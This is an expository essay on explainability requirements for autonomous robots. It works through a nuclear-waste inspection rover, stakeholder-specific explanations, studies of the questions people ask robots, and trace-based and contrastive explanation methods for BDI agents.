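# What an autonomous robot must explain: how the asker's role, the question and the time available shape the answer

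## What it means to require a robot to explain itself

An autonomous robot's software makes decisions without a human choosing each one. The people who build, direct, inspect or meet such a robot sometimes need to know why it did something, or why it will not do something else. A system's ability to answer them is usually called explainability. An explainability requirement states what the system must be able to explain, to whom, in which situation and for what purpose. The reasons for imposing one are mostly practical. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) points out that explanations help engineers find and fix bugs, and that users who know nothing about a system's inner workings may come to distrust it or make drastic errors when operating it.

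The need can be urgent, as a 2019 incident in California showed. Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in the parking lot of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, and went for help to a security robot with the word "POLICE" on its body. She pressed its emergency alert button several times. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she said, as quoted by IFLScience from an NBC News report. According to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which draws on the same report, the robot asked her to step aside and continued along its preprogrammed path, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. Someone else had to phone the police. Fifteen minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

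This happened because the button connected to Knightscope, the company that operates the robot, rather than to the police department. The department could not watch the robot's live video either. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new "RoboCop" stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* reported that the police had announced the robot that June as a visual deterrent and a source of round-the-clock surveillance. Knightscope has since said in an undated post that the button reaches police dispatchers.

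In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), of Tufts University, read the episode as an unanswered question, "Why won't you call the police?" They set it on a boardwalk, near Los Angeles on one page and in Santa Clarita on another, but Gizmodo and Knightscope both put the robot in Salt Lake Park. They suggest several things the robot could have offered, even unprompted: a statement of its role and tasks, a rule such as having to stay off the sand, or the fact that only an authorised city official could redirect it. The sand rule belongs to the boardwalk setting, though Gizmodo does report that the robot could use only cement walkways. None of these answers would have told Guebara that the button did not reach the police and that she should phone them, which is what she needed to know. Arnold and colleagues hold that an explanation must correspond to how the system actually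 works, and the fact that mattered here was where the button led. Connecting the button to the police would have been better than explaining it, but until someone did, a sentence saying that it was not connected would have saved her the time she spent pushing it.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

People often confuse explainability with interpretability and transparency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything the model does to clarify its internal workings. A model is transparent if a person can understand it without an added explanation. The patrol robot could therefore have been explainable without being transparent, since a spoken message would have been enough and nobody would have had to read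 its code.

Much research on explainable AI concerns why a model produced a particular output, for instance which stripes in a photograph led a classifier to label it "zebra". Sakai and Nagai (2021), in their survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, argue that a robot's user instead wants to know how the robot arrived at an action. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may wonder what it is doing, how it will get the drink cold, and why it chose the pantry. If the robot replies that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, it answers only the last question. Sakai and Nagai also observe that nobody had yet clearly defined explainability for autonomous robots.

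Requirements engineers, who turn people's needs into conditions that a system must meet, qualified the term "explainable". *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar that January at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, concluded that a system is explainable only with respect to certain aspects and to certain groups.

Bohlender and Köhl, whose paper grew out of the seminar, define an explanation as a representation of some information that makes any representative member of a target group understand a particular thing, the explanandum. Whether a representation is an explanation therefore depends on who is looking at it. For example, a navigation system might lead a driver off the freeway and straight back on at the next opportunity because of a traffic message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the log would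 explain nothing to the average driver. An accident symbol on the map, which carries the same information, might.

Because a representation can misrepresent, the definition also excludes a plausible story that lacks the relevant information about the behaviour, even if people find it convincing. Nor is it enough for people to think they understand. Bohlender and Köhl suggest checking understanding by its effects, for example whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after hearing the explanation. They acknowledge that this test has a weakness, because an engineer who is simply given the fix can repair the bug without understanding it any better.

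Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to certification in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. A non-functional requirement sets a quality that a system must have, such as security, while a functional requirement sets a task that it must perform. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) restate the resulting template in *In Terms of Explainability*, and in slightly plainer words it reads as follows.

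Whether a system is explainable depends on the target group *G*, the context *C*, and the aspect *Y* of the thing being explained, *X*. The system is explainable for that combination if and only if some means *M* can produce, in context *C*, an explanation that makes any representative of *G* understand aspect *Y* of *X*.

The means *M* can be almost anything. Bohlender and Köhl count a printed manual or a human expert, and reserve the term "self-explainable" for a system that produces its own explanations. They had already suggested adding the context *C* to their definition, with time in mind, since a complicated matter may be explainable in one context but not in another where time is short. This is supported by an argument from information theory. An explanation has to carry at least the information that understanding requires, which sets a minimum size for the explanation and therefore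 a minimum time to process all of it. If that is right, some questions have no adequate answer in the time available, however the answer is worded.

Leue and colleagues compare this template with three later definitions and propose a merged one. They take the goal of the explanation, written θ, from earlier work by Schwammberger and others. The goal matters because the same facts might be used to calm a worried user or to help an engineer make a repair, and an explanation that achieves one may be useless for the other. They also soften the verb to say that an explanation "contributes to" understanding, since explaining usually takes several exchanges.

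Their other refinement separates the system that explains from the system that needs explaining, and gives each its own context. For example, a man called Bob tries repeatedly to get coffee from a smart machine and gives up; later an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still being cleaned. The explanation comes at a different time and place from the failure, and through different software. Comparing the time of the explanation, *t*<sub>E</sub>, with the time of the event, *t*<sub>X</sub>, shows whether the explanation comes before, during or after the event. When the two systems are the same, the system is self-explainable.

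They finish by tightening the definition considerably, so that only "provably correct information" that "measurably contributes" to understanding counts as an explanation. This looks too strict for a robot. They argue that correct explanations of engineered systems are achievable because these systems correspond to models from the ground up, but they concede that models of a system's surroundings are idealised, and a mobile robot's reasons are largely about its surroundings. Suppose a faulty sensor leads a robot to register an obstacle in an empty corridor and turn. "It turned because it registered an obstacle" is a faithful explanation, since it matches the process that produced the behaviour, but "there was an obstacle" is false. A workable requirement would insist on proof that the explanation matches the robot's process and leave claims about the surroundings for a person to check. The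 support for the new definition is also thin so far, consisting of an analysis of existing literature and two traffic scenarios with no real users.

### A rover in a nuclear waste store

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) describe a robot simple enough to try the template on. Their paper, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, is dated October 2022 and appeared as a preprint in June 2026. The robot is a wheeled rover in a store of steel drums that hold low-level radioactive waste. It patrols a series of waypoints, which are fixed positions on its map, and takes a radiation reading at each one to assess whether the drums are intact. It must keep a given distance from the drums and not collide with obstacles, and it must avoid areas of high radiation if it can. It reports its readings and any high-radiation areas for people to investigate later.

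The words "if it can" make avoiding radiation closer to a strong preference, whereas the distance from the drums is a limit. An operator (the person who directs or supervises the rover while it works) would want to know which of the two caused a refusal, because only a preference can be overridden.

Luckcuck and colleagues use a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent to make the rover's main decisions. The agent is a program that chooses among plans using explicit, stored statements. Its beliefs are what it has recorded about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms come from the philosophy of human action, but using them here doesn't imply that the program has a mind. Programmers write the plans in advance, and the agent selects one that fits its current beliefs and follows it until new information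 triggers another.

Suppose the rover is heading for its next waypoint when its radiation reading rises. Software converts the raw number into a belief that radiation ahead is high, that belief triggers a plan to go around, and the rover turns. A program can store each step as a separate item and look it up later. In the proposed design, all the rover's information passes through, or at least reaches, a "Central Executive", which contains the agent and an Explainer that builds answers from what it has stored. A neural network does not produce such a list of reasons, so the design limits machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying camera images.

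An operator can learn from the stored beliefs that the rover turned because it believed an obstacle was ahead, but not why the image classifier mistook a shadow for an obstacle, if that is what happened. The Explainer also keeps raw sensor data, so the operator could look at the image, but would then have to work out the explanation without the robot's help.

Below is an illustration of the template filled in for the rover, with the goal added as Leue and colleagues propose.

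| Part of the template | Filling for the rover |
|---|---|
| System | The inspection rover |
| Means (*M*) | The Explainer, using the agent's stored beliefs and plan choices |
| Target group (*G*) | Operators with training on the rover and no programming background |
| Context (*C*) | The control room, with the patrol still under way |
| Explanandum (*X*) | A departure from the planned route |
| Aspect (*Y*) | The belief and the rule that triggered the change |
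| Goal (θ) | The operator can decide whether the new route should stand |

A requirement in this form lets a tester fail the rover for explanations that "The rover shall be explainable" would allow. If the rover prints its internal log, it has explained itself to a developer but not to *G*. If its answer arrives after the patrol is over, it has missed *C* and is too late for the operator's decision. If it cites an obstacle when the agent changed course because of radiation, the answer is unfaithful, even if it satisfies the operator.

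### What may change the answer

Luckcuck and colleagues also claim that the context of a question may change the explanation the rover should give. The asker's role may alter its level of detail or its format, and time pressure may call for a shorter reply. The explanation may also depend on whether the question is about something the robot did or about something it will do, will not do or cannot do. These factors correspond closely to parts of the template: role to the target group, time pressure to the context, and the type of question to the explanandum. The goal is missing from their list, perhaps because they take it to follow from the role. But the role does not always determine the goal, since an operator may ask about a detour in order to overrule it or only to write up the shift.

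They describe theirs as a vision paper, and it argues for a design without testing it. They had not implemented the architecture, and they name developing and implementing it as the main work ahead. No operator or inspector questioned a working rover, and nobody compared a short answer with a long one. They make the claim itself in a couple of sentences, hedged with "may".

Its parts do not all need the same kind of evidence, though. The difference between explaining past action and future inaction follows largely from how the agent works, so reading the design is enough to establish it. To explain a past action, the Explainer can consult what it has stored. For a future inaction there may be nothing stored, so the Explainer has to make the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, which Luckcuck and colleagues call a dry run. Only studies with people can settle whether inspectors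 benefit from more detail than operators do, or whether a terse answer helps anyone in an emergency.

The paper also leaves open what should happen when the factors call for different answers, as they did in Huntington Park. A bystander, a member of the public who meets a robot without choosing to use it, knows little about the machine and so needs more background than a trained operator. But Guebara had a fight in front of her and no time for background. The rover's two questioners, by contrast, are an operator and a nuclear inspector, who both know roughly what the machine is for.

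## How the explanation changes with who is asking

An operator who sees the rover leave its route may have a minute to decide whether to send it back. An inspector might read about the same detour a month later and want to know whether any drums went unchecked. Both could ask why the rover turned, but an answer that suited one could be nearly useless to the other.

Researchers usually handle this difference through stakeholder roles, which describe a person's relation to the robot, such as developer, operator, regulator, investigator or bystander. A role only partly determines what a person needs to know, though this approach assumes it does so fully. Roles are still a sensible place to start.

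### Lists of roles

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system. Creators own or build it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate the system. If a bank uses software to judge loan applications, the clerk who deals with the applicant is an operator, the senior staff who decide how to act on the software's scores are executors, and the applicant is a decision-subject.

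One person can hold several of these roles. Someone using a phone to plan a drive, for example, is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. It is also not always clear who holds a given role. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor of a medical recommendation is the doctor who proposes the treatment or the patient who accepts it.

They also distinguish explainability, which concerns the causes of particular outputs, from transparency, which concerns the system's internal workings and the data that trained it. Creators need both because they want to improve the system. Executors mostly need explainability. Data-subjects usually don't see any outputs, so only transparency can help them.

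This scheme fits software that advises people better than it fits a robot that acts. The rover chooses its own route, so the executor has little to do except overrule it, and the operator normally does that. Decision-subjects are also easy to miss. They include workers who may rely on the rover's readings when they enter the store after a patrol, and a requirement that listed only developers, operators and inspectors would leave them out.

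In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) sort the people who need explanations of self-driving cars into three broad classes. Class A covers end users and society, including passengers, a driver who can take over, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users. Class B covers developers and the technicians who repair the vehicles. Class C covers regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Omeiza and colleagues hold that the level of detail, the type of explanation and the means of communication all vary with the recipient and purpose.

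Class A is very wide. A passenger may have a screen and a whole journey to read it, and a pedestrian has neither. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, therefore divide the class into people inside the vehicle and people outside it. This separates pedestrians from passengers, but it also groups cyclists with remote operators, such as the rover's, who can assist or drive the vehicle from elsewhere. Location is not a very good guide to what people need to know, since a cyclist needs to know whether the vehicle will stop, and a remote operator needs to know why it plans to take a different route.

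Researchers often don't say who their explanations are for. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on explainable automated vehicles, published between 2018 and 2023, and found that only 67 named the intended audience. The rest explained the predictions of models and were evidently meant for technical users. Such explanations do no harm if only engineers see them, but it becomes a problem if a manufacturer shows one, such as a heat map, to a passenger.

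Researchers can also name an audience without consulting it. Omeiza and colleagues tabulate twenty explanation techniques for vehicles and other robots, and twelve rest only on the researchers' own experience, with no user study.

### What each role has to decide

Knowing the asker's role is most useful for writing a requirement when it shows what the asker has to decide. A developer who asks about the rover's detour has to decide whether anything needs fixing and, if so, which part. The developer therefore needs a log they can search and replay, containing the full sequence of sensor values, beliefs and plans, including the plans the agent rejected.

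In *Interpretability requirements*, an undated guidance page for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward writes that developers mostly need global explanations, which describe how the whole system decides. Local explanations, which cover a single decision, are for end users and accident investigations, although developers need some for unusual cases. This generalisation suits machine learning, where nobody wrote the decision rules down. The rover's programmers wrote its plans by hand and can read them, so a developer who asks about a detour is more likely to need a local explanation.

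An operator has to decide whether to let the new route stand. The explanation should cover why the route changed, whether the rule behind the change is a limit or a preference, and what the rover will do next. A line or two on the display the operator is already watching is usually enough. Tomsett and colleagues add that operators may need to know something about the system's internals to give it good inputs. For example, an operator who knows that high readings trigger detours can take that into account when placing waypoints.

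An inspector or regulator has to decide whether the rover meets the conditions for its use. One detour is little evidence of that, so the answer has to connect the event to the record of earlier patrols. It also has to make sense to someone who wasn't there, so it must include dates, units and supporting evidence in a document the inspector can keep. The inspector needs all of this to make the decision, and the law may entitle them to more.

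Investigators have the narrower task of reconstructing one event. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate it with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union. A self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. An explanation of what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would give investigators clues to the cause, whereas a summary of how such vehicles generally behave would not.

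A bystander may have to decide within seconds whether to step aside, wait or phone someone. One fact is often enough, as it would have been for Cogo Guebara in Huntington Park. The robot has to convey it through plain speech, a sound, a light or a sign, because a bystander has no display and no training.

These decisions can bring people's interests into conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want applicants to understand its scoring software too well, since they could then game it. The managers of a waste store might have a better reason to withhold information, because a public account that gave the exact position of the most radioactive drums could help an intruder. A requirement may therefore need to state what the robot must withhold from a given audience as well as what it must tell them.

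### One detour, four answers

Suppose the rover is approaching Waypoint B when its radiation reading rises above the threshold at which it prefers to avoid an area. It turns away and goes on to Waypoint C without taking a reading at B. The table gives four examples of how it might explain this. The details are invented, and the figures are in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h), a unit of radiation dose rate.

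| Who asks | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Developer | 10:42:07. Dose rate 62 µSv/h, avoidance threshold 50. New belief: high radiation ahead. Active goal: inspect Waypoint B. Applicable plans: continue to B; skip B and go to C. Selected: skip B, under the rule that prefers avoidance. Sensor data and software version attached. |
| Operator | Turned away from Waypoint B because radiation ahead is 62 µSv/h, above the avoidance threshold of 50. No reading taken at B. Now heading for Waypoint C. Avoidance is a preference, so you can send the rover back. |
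| Safety inspector | On 3 March at 10:42 the rover measured 62 µSv/h on its approach to Waypoint B, against an avoidance threshold of 50, and went on to Waypoint C. It took no reading at B, so this patrol holds no evidence about the drums there. The most recent reading at B dates from 2 March. The rover kept the required distance from all drums. Last sensor calibration: 12 January. Full log attached. |
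| Member of the public | This robot checks radiation levels around stored waste drums. Today it skipped one checkpoint because its sensor showed a high reading nearby. It has reported the reading to staff. The site's information office can answer further questions. |

The developer's answer leaves out what the reading means for the drums and what anyone should do about it, because the developer is checking whether the software behaved as intended. The rejected plan matters more for that check than the state of the store.

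The operator's answer leaves out the rejected plan and the software version because they take time to read and wouldn't affect whether the operator sends the rover back or lets it carry on. It includes the figure of 62 because a reading of 600 might lead to a different choice.

The inspector's answer omits the option of sending the rover back, since inspectors don't direct it. It leaves the agent's plans to the attached log, which the inspector can check if they doubt the summary. It does include the calibration date, although the rover didn't use that date in its reasoning. An Explainer that could read only the agent's beliefs and plans could not supply the date, so to meet the inspector's needs, the designers would have to connect the Explainer to the maintenance records.

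The public answer leaves out figures, because a dose rate means little to someone with nothing to compare it to. It also leaves out the location, for the security reason above. It doesn't say that the public is safe, which is probably what a neighbour reading the site's web page would most want to know, because the rover has only measured radiation inside the store. Someone with readings from outside the building would have to add that reassurance, if those readings supported it.

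The answers include different details, but they are drawn from the same record and give the same cause. This could be made a requirement, so that an inspector who compares the public statement with the log does not find radiation given as the cause in one and an obstacle in the other.

### What people ask

All four are answers to a "why" question. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) found in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that people mostly ask other things, at least about robots that do housework. They recruited 100 participants online. Each watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores such as packing a lunchbox or making a bed, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. A few of the reports mentioned failures, such as a broken plate.

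After each scenario, participants wrote four questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Wachowiak and colleagues removed 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, and sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

| What the question is about | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did, and with what | 21.4% |
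| What the robot is able to do | 12.6% |
| How well the task went, or how hard it was | 10.7% |
| Why the robot did or did not do something | 9.8% |
| The state of the surroundings | 8.1% |
| Times, durations and frequencies | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% |
| The robot's understanding, opinions or "emotions" | 6.2% |
| Potential problems and how the robot would handle them | 6.1% |
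| How the robot decided something | 5.4% |
| What the robot will do next, or what needs doing | 4.3% |
| Technical details | 2.7% |

Why-questions came fourth, even though the first prompt asked for questions "in response to which the robot has to explain itself". Their estimated mean importance rating was 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53.

Questions about potential problems scored highest, at 4.01. They included what would happen if the robot dropped a piece of clothing, and how it detects and corrects its own mistakes. These questions scored 0.43 points higher than why-questions, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, every category averaged above 3.5, so participants did not regard why-questions as unimportant.

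According to Wachowiak and colleagues, most research in explainable robotics concentrates on why-questions, but these make up only about one in ten of the questions in their dataset. That share slightly understates what the research covers, because someone who asks how a robot knew or decided something is also asking for its reasons. Including those two categories still brings the total to only about 22%.

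To answer many of the other questions, a robot needs a record of what happened more than a reason for it. For example, it can tell a user what temperature it cooked the food at only if someone set it up beforehand to store the temperature. The questions that participants rated most important are harder to answer because they are about things that have not happened. To tell an operator what it would do if the radiation also rose near Waypoint C, the rover would need something like the dry run that Luckcuck and colleagues propose.

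I would be a mistake to conclude that robots can neglect "why".

The videos averaged 35 seconds and mostly showed robots succeeding at familiar chores. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add clips of robots making errors or breaking social norms. A rover that abandons a waypoint gives people more reason to ask why than a robot packing a lunchbox does. Participants were also rating questions they had just made up, about robots they were not responsible for. The study is good evidence of what people want to ask while watching ordinary housework, but much weaker evidence of what an operator would want to ask when facing an unexpected detour.

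The questions also depended on what people had already seen. People asked about the details of what the robot did in 36% of questions after written reports but only 16% after videos, which show many of those details. An inspector with a written summary would likewise ask more about these details than an operator with a live camera feed, and their questions might well change if they swapped sources.

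### Differences within a role

The participants in that study asked different questions even though they all had roughly the same role, as possible owners of a household robot. Wachowiak and colleagues compared 76 people who reported little experience with robots to 24 who reported more. Novices devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of what the robot did and 9.8% to the state of the surroundings, against 15.7% and 3.1% for the experienced group. Experienced participants asked more about potential problems and about how the robot made decisions. These differences are suggestive at best, because the experienced group was so small.

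People who felt more positive about robots also thought it more important that a robot could answer their questions, though attitudes and experience together explained only 14% of the variation in the average ratings. Participants' baseline ratings had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, which was larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated categories. Some of that spread probably reflects how generously people use a five-point scale, but it gives little support to the idea of a standard user.

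In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) found similar variety among professionals. They interviewed 18 people who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including command-and-control software, tools for intelligence analysis and controls for drones. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or that they needed better ones than they had been given. One had never felt a need to understand an algorithm in detail. Another complained that explanations always stopped short, and wanted to know exactly what the AI was "thinking" when something happened.

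Some interviewees needed to explain the system to somebody else. Lawyers have to explain it to clients and trainers to trainees, and one interviewee described giving a commander an answer while admitting that he did not know how the software had produced it. Such a person needs more explanation than their own decision requires. The rover's operator can decide whether to send it back to Waypoint B after reading two lines, but those lines may not be enough to answer an inspector who phones an hour later. A requirement that considered only the operator's decision would overlook this need.

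Hoffman and colleagues found that the explanations people need vary with their role only to a limited extent, and less than the researchers had expected. Nearly all the interviewees had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. Lawyers, procurement staff and policymakers, for example, all wanted to know a system's biases and the conditions under which it stops working well. Most comments were about how a system works in general, which does not fit well with Ward's view that end users need local explanations.

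Interviewees also valued access to people, such as an engineer they trusted or a vendor who would not "dumb things down", and several preferred to change the inputs and see what happened. Even a good explanation written in advance for a role provides neither.

The interviewees were senior or mid-career professionals, all with postgraduate degrees. Few had worked mainly with robots, and none was interviewed as a bystander. Eighteen such interviews can show that people in one role want different things, but not how much of the difference is due to role.

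Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, make a more general objection to roles. Defining people by role confuses what they know with what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet they need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. Roles also imply that people's needs are fixed, but those needs change as people get used to a system. And almost everyone has some goals in common, such as working out whether to trust the system.

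Suresh and colleagues propose describing people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject that the data are about, or the wider setting. Needs range from long-term goals to immediate tasks. Two inspectors at the waste store might have the same job and face the same decision, but one trained in radiation protection and the other in software. The first might not understand the agent's plan names, and the second might not know whether 62 µSv/h is a high dose rate. An operator with twenty years in the building might already know that one stack of drums always reads high, and need no explanation.

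This describes people better than a job title does, and Suresh and colleagues found that it could describe the users in 58 published papers. But it has not been shown to produce better explanations, and it is harder to put into a requirement, because a tester can recruit five operators more easily than five people with a particular mixture of formal and personal knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to let the role set the first answer, state the decision and the assumed knowledge alongside it, and let the person ask for more. The operator would get the two lines and could then ask for the inspector's version or the log.

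### People who only pass by

Being able to ask a robot for more explanation doesn't help someone who has already walked past it. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) consider people who meet robots on pavements and in other public places without using them or knowing much about them. In the United States, someone who reasonably believes that physical harm is imminent may respond with proportionate force. Zhu and colleagues argue that, because a robot is property, this rule could justify destroying it even when the threat to the person is fairly small.

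In one imagined case, a tired person walks home at night with a robot rolling quietly behind. The robot keeps a constant distance, which is meant to be considerate, and then speeds up to overtake. The walker could reasonably take this for stalking. An explanation afterwards would come too late, and the walker probably wouldn't receive one anyway. Explanations after the fact serve people who still have access to the robot or its records, such as operators, developers and courts, and most passers-by have access to neither.

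Zhu and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably explain itself on the spot, because people may be wearing headphones, building work may drown out speech, some people may not be able to see a screen, and not everyone speaks the robot's language. They put more hope in legibility, which is how easily people can tell what a robot intends by watching it. A car's turn signal, for example, gives others the information they need without explaining why the driver is turning. Zhu and colleagues also want researchers to look for rules of conduct that robots could follow consistently, so that people would learn what to expect.

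The same paper contains much of the reply to this argument. Such rules are not yet established, and copying human manners may not work. In one experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but a human more trustworthy when approaching slowly. Legible behaviour can also cause problems. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that tries to stay visible to a man at a bus stop and ends up blocking his view of the bus numbers. A light or gesture can go unnoticed, as a spoken message can. Zhu and colleagues also accept that explanations can make a robot more legible. Their scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

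Some things also can't be conveyed by a robot's conduct, whatever rules it follows. The patrol robot in Huntington Park was legible in that anyone could see it was continuing along its path. But Guebara could not have learned from its movement where the alert button led, though she could have learned it from a printed label beside the button. Whether passers-by can get an explanation afterward also depends partly on the operating company's choices. The company could print a phone number and an identification number on the robot's body so that people could ask about an encounter later. The person walking home at night would still need the robot to keep further back.

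## Explaining what the robot has done

An operator who finds the rover at Waypoint C may ask, "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" Luckcuck and colleagues use this question to show how their design would produce an explanation of a past action. In their example, the rover turned away from B because of an obstacle, not radiation.

### From a sensor reading to an answer

The rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when a sensor detects something close ahead, and the agent registers an obstacle on the route. Its plans determine what it does next. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), a plan consists of a triggering event, a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a sequence of steps. The plan for driving to B requires a clear route, so the agent drops it and chooses the plan for driving to C.

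The stored reasoning trace might look like this (the details are invented):

| No. | Time | Entry | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:30 | Goal: take a reading at each waypoint | – |
| 2 | 10:41:31 | Plan chosen: drive from A to B | 1 |
| 3 | 10:42:01 | Battery at 71% | – |
| 4 | 10:42:03 | Range sensor: object 1.2 m ahead; camera image saved | – |
| 5 | 10:42:03 | New belief: obstacle between A and B | 4 |
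| 6 | 10:42:03 | Plan to drive to B dropped: route no longer clear | 2, 5 |
| 7 | 10:42:04 | Plan chosen: drive to C; route clear | 1, 6 |
| 8 | 10:42:05 | Action: turn and drive towards C | 7 |

To answer the operator, the Explainer finds the action in entry 8 and works backwards through the last column. The rover turned because the agent had chosen the plan for C, the agent chose that plan because it had dropped the plan for B, and so on back to the range sensor. The trace has to include these links because the order of events doesn't show what caused what. For example, the battery reading also came before the turn but played no part in it.

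The Explainer then chooses which causes to mention. It can leave out entry 1, because the operator already knows that the rover is supposed to visit the waypoints, but it should keep entries 5 and 6, which separate C from B. Finally, it puts the chosen causes into words. Luckcuck and colleagues have the rover reply that "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle ahead of me", between A and B, and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. They suggest adding a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check it. The phrase "my sensors tell me" also helps, by reminding the operator that the sensors may be wrong.

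### Why one component receives everything

At 10:42 nobody knows what the operator will ask or which readings the answer will need. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore route all the rover's information through the Central Executive. This could create a bottleneck, so they let components communicate directly as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time.

If part of the system operates entirely separately, they say, its behaviour will be difficult to explain. The robot may even give a misleading answer, which can be worse than none. Suppose the rover has a bumper switch wired straight to the motors, which stops the wheels when something touches it and sends no signal to the Explainer. A minute after the switch stops the rover, the agent detects that the rover is late for Waypoint B and chooses the plan for C. The trace contains an unbroken chain of causes, and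 the Explainer tells the operator that the rover went to C because it was running late. Every entry in the trace is accurate, but the answer omits the collision, and the operator has no reason to suspect a gap.

Engineers may have a good reason to wire the switch that way, because an emergency stop should work even if the agent has crashed. They can leave the wiring as it is and send the Explainer a copy of the signal.

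### Why-questions as a debugging tool

The methods for answering questions from a trace began as tools for programmers. Ko and Myers had shown that software that could answer "why?" and "why not?" questions could dramatically improve people's debugging of programs in Java and in Alice, a teaching language. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions*, adapted the approach to AgentSpeak, a language for writing BDI agents, and formally defined the questions and their answers. Agent programs suit this approach. Hindriks (2012) pointed out in *Debugging is explaining* that a programmer looking for a bug has to explain why the program behaved unexpectedly, and that an agent chooses its actions based on its beliefs, which the programmer can inspect.

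A why-not question about the past needs a slightly different search, because the trace has no entry for an action that never happened. The software can start from the plan that would have produced the action and check why the agent didn't carry it out. The triggering event may not have occurred, the condition may have failed, or the agent may have preferred another plan. For "Why didn't you go to Waypoint B?" the software would find the failed condition in entry 6. Questions about why the robot won't do something in the future need a dry run instead.

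In 2020 Koeman, Dennis and others applied this work to end users with a "Why did you do that?" button. The button follows a chain of stored events back through the agent's run, and Luckcuck and colleagues suggest it for producing the rover's answers. The idea comes from omniscient debugging, the subject of *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*. An omniscient debugger records a whole run so that a programmer can return to any point in it.

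Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that the explanations Hindriks and Winikoff derived from debugging features mainly suit developers. A button press also doesn't show what the user expected to happen, which is the best guide to what to leave out of the chain.

### What a contrastive question leaves out

When the operator says "instead of Waypoint B", they name the alternative they expected, which researchers call the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil to filter a full explanation.

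The method works on a goal-plan tree, which has the agent's main goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. An explanation can contain desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between available options. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get it free from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, from a machine in Ann's office if Ann is there, or from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

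- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the robot fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two factors are relevant: it had its own card and preferred to use it. The other factors explain why it chose the kitchen, where either card would have worked.

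The software finds the lowest point in the tree that leads to both the action and the foil, because that is where the agent chose between them. It discards the goals and conditions above that point. It also discards the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that people ask about the first thing that surprised them. If the asker doesn't name a foil, the software works out the possible foils and removes a factor only if every foil would exclude it.

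Suppose the rover's tree has a choice between waiting and driving on, and below that a choice between B and C. The answer to "Why C instead of B?" would be that the route to B was blocked and the route to C was clear. The answer to "Why C instead of waiting?" would add the preference for driving on. Neither answer would include the rule against collisions that the rover cites in the dialogue by Luckcuck and colleagues. The tree stores the condition that the route must be clear, but not the programmer's reason for writing it, so someone would have to add that reason separately.

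Winikoff measured the reduction in length on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. This is encouraging because real robots would probably have much larger trees than the rover's.

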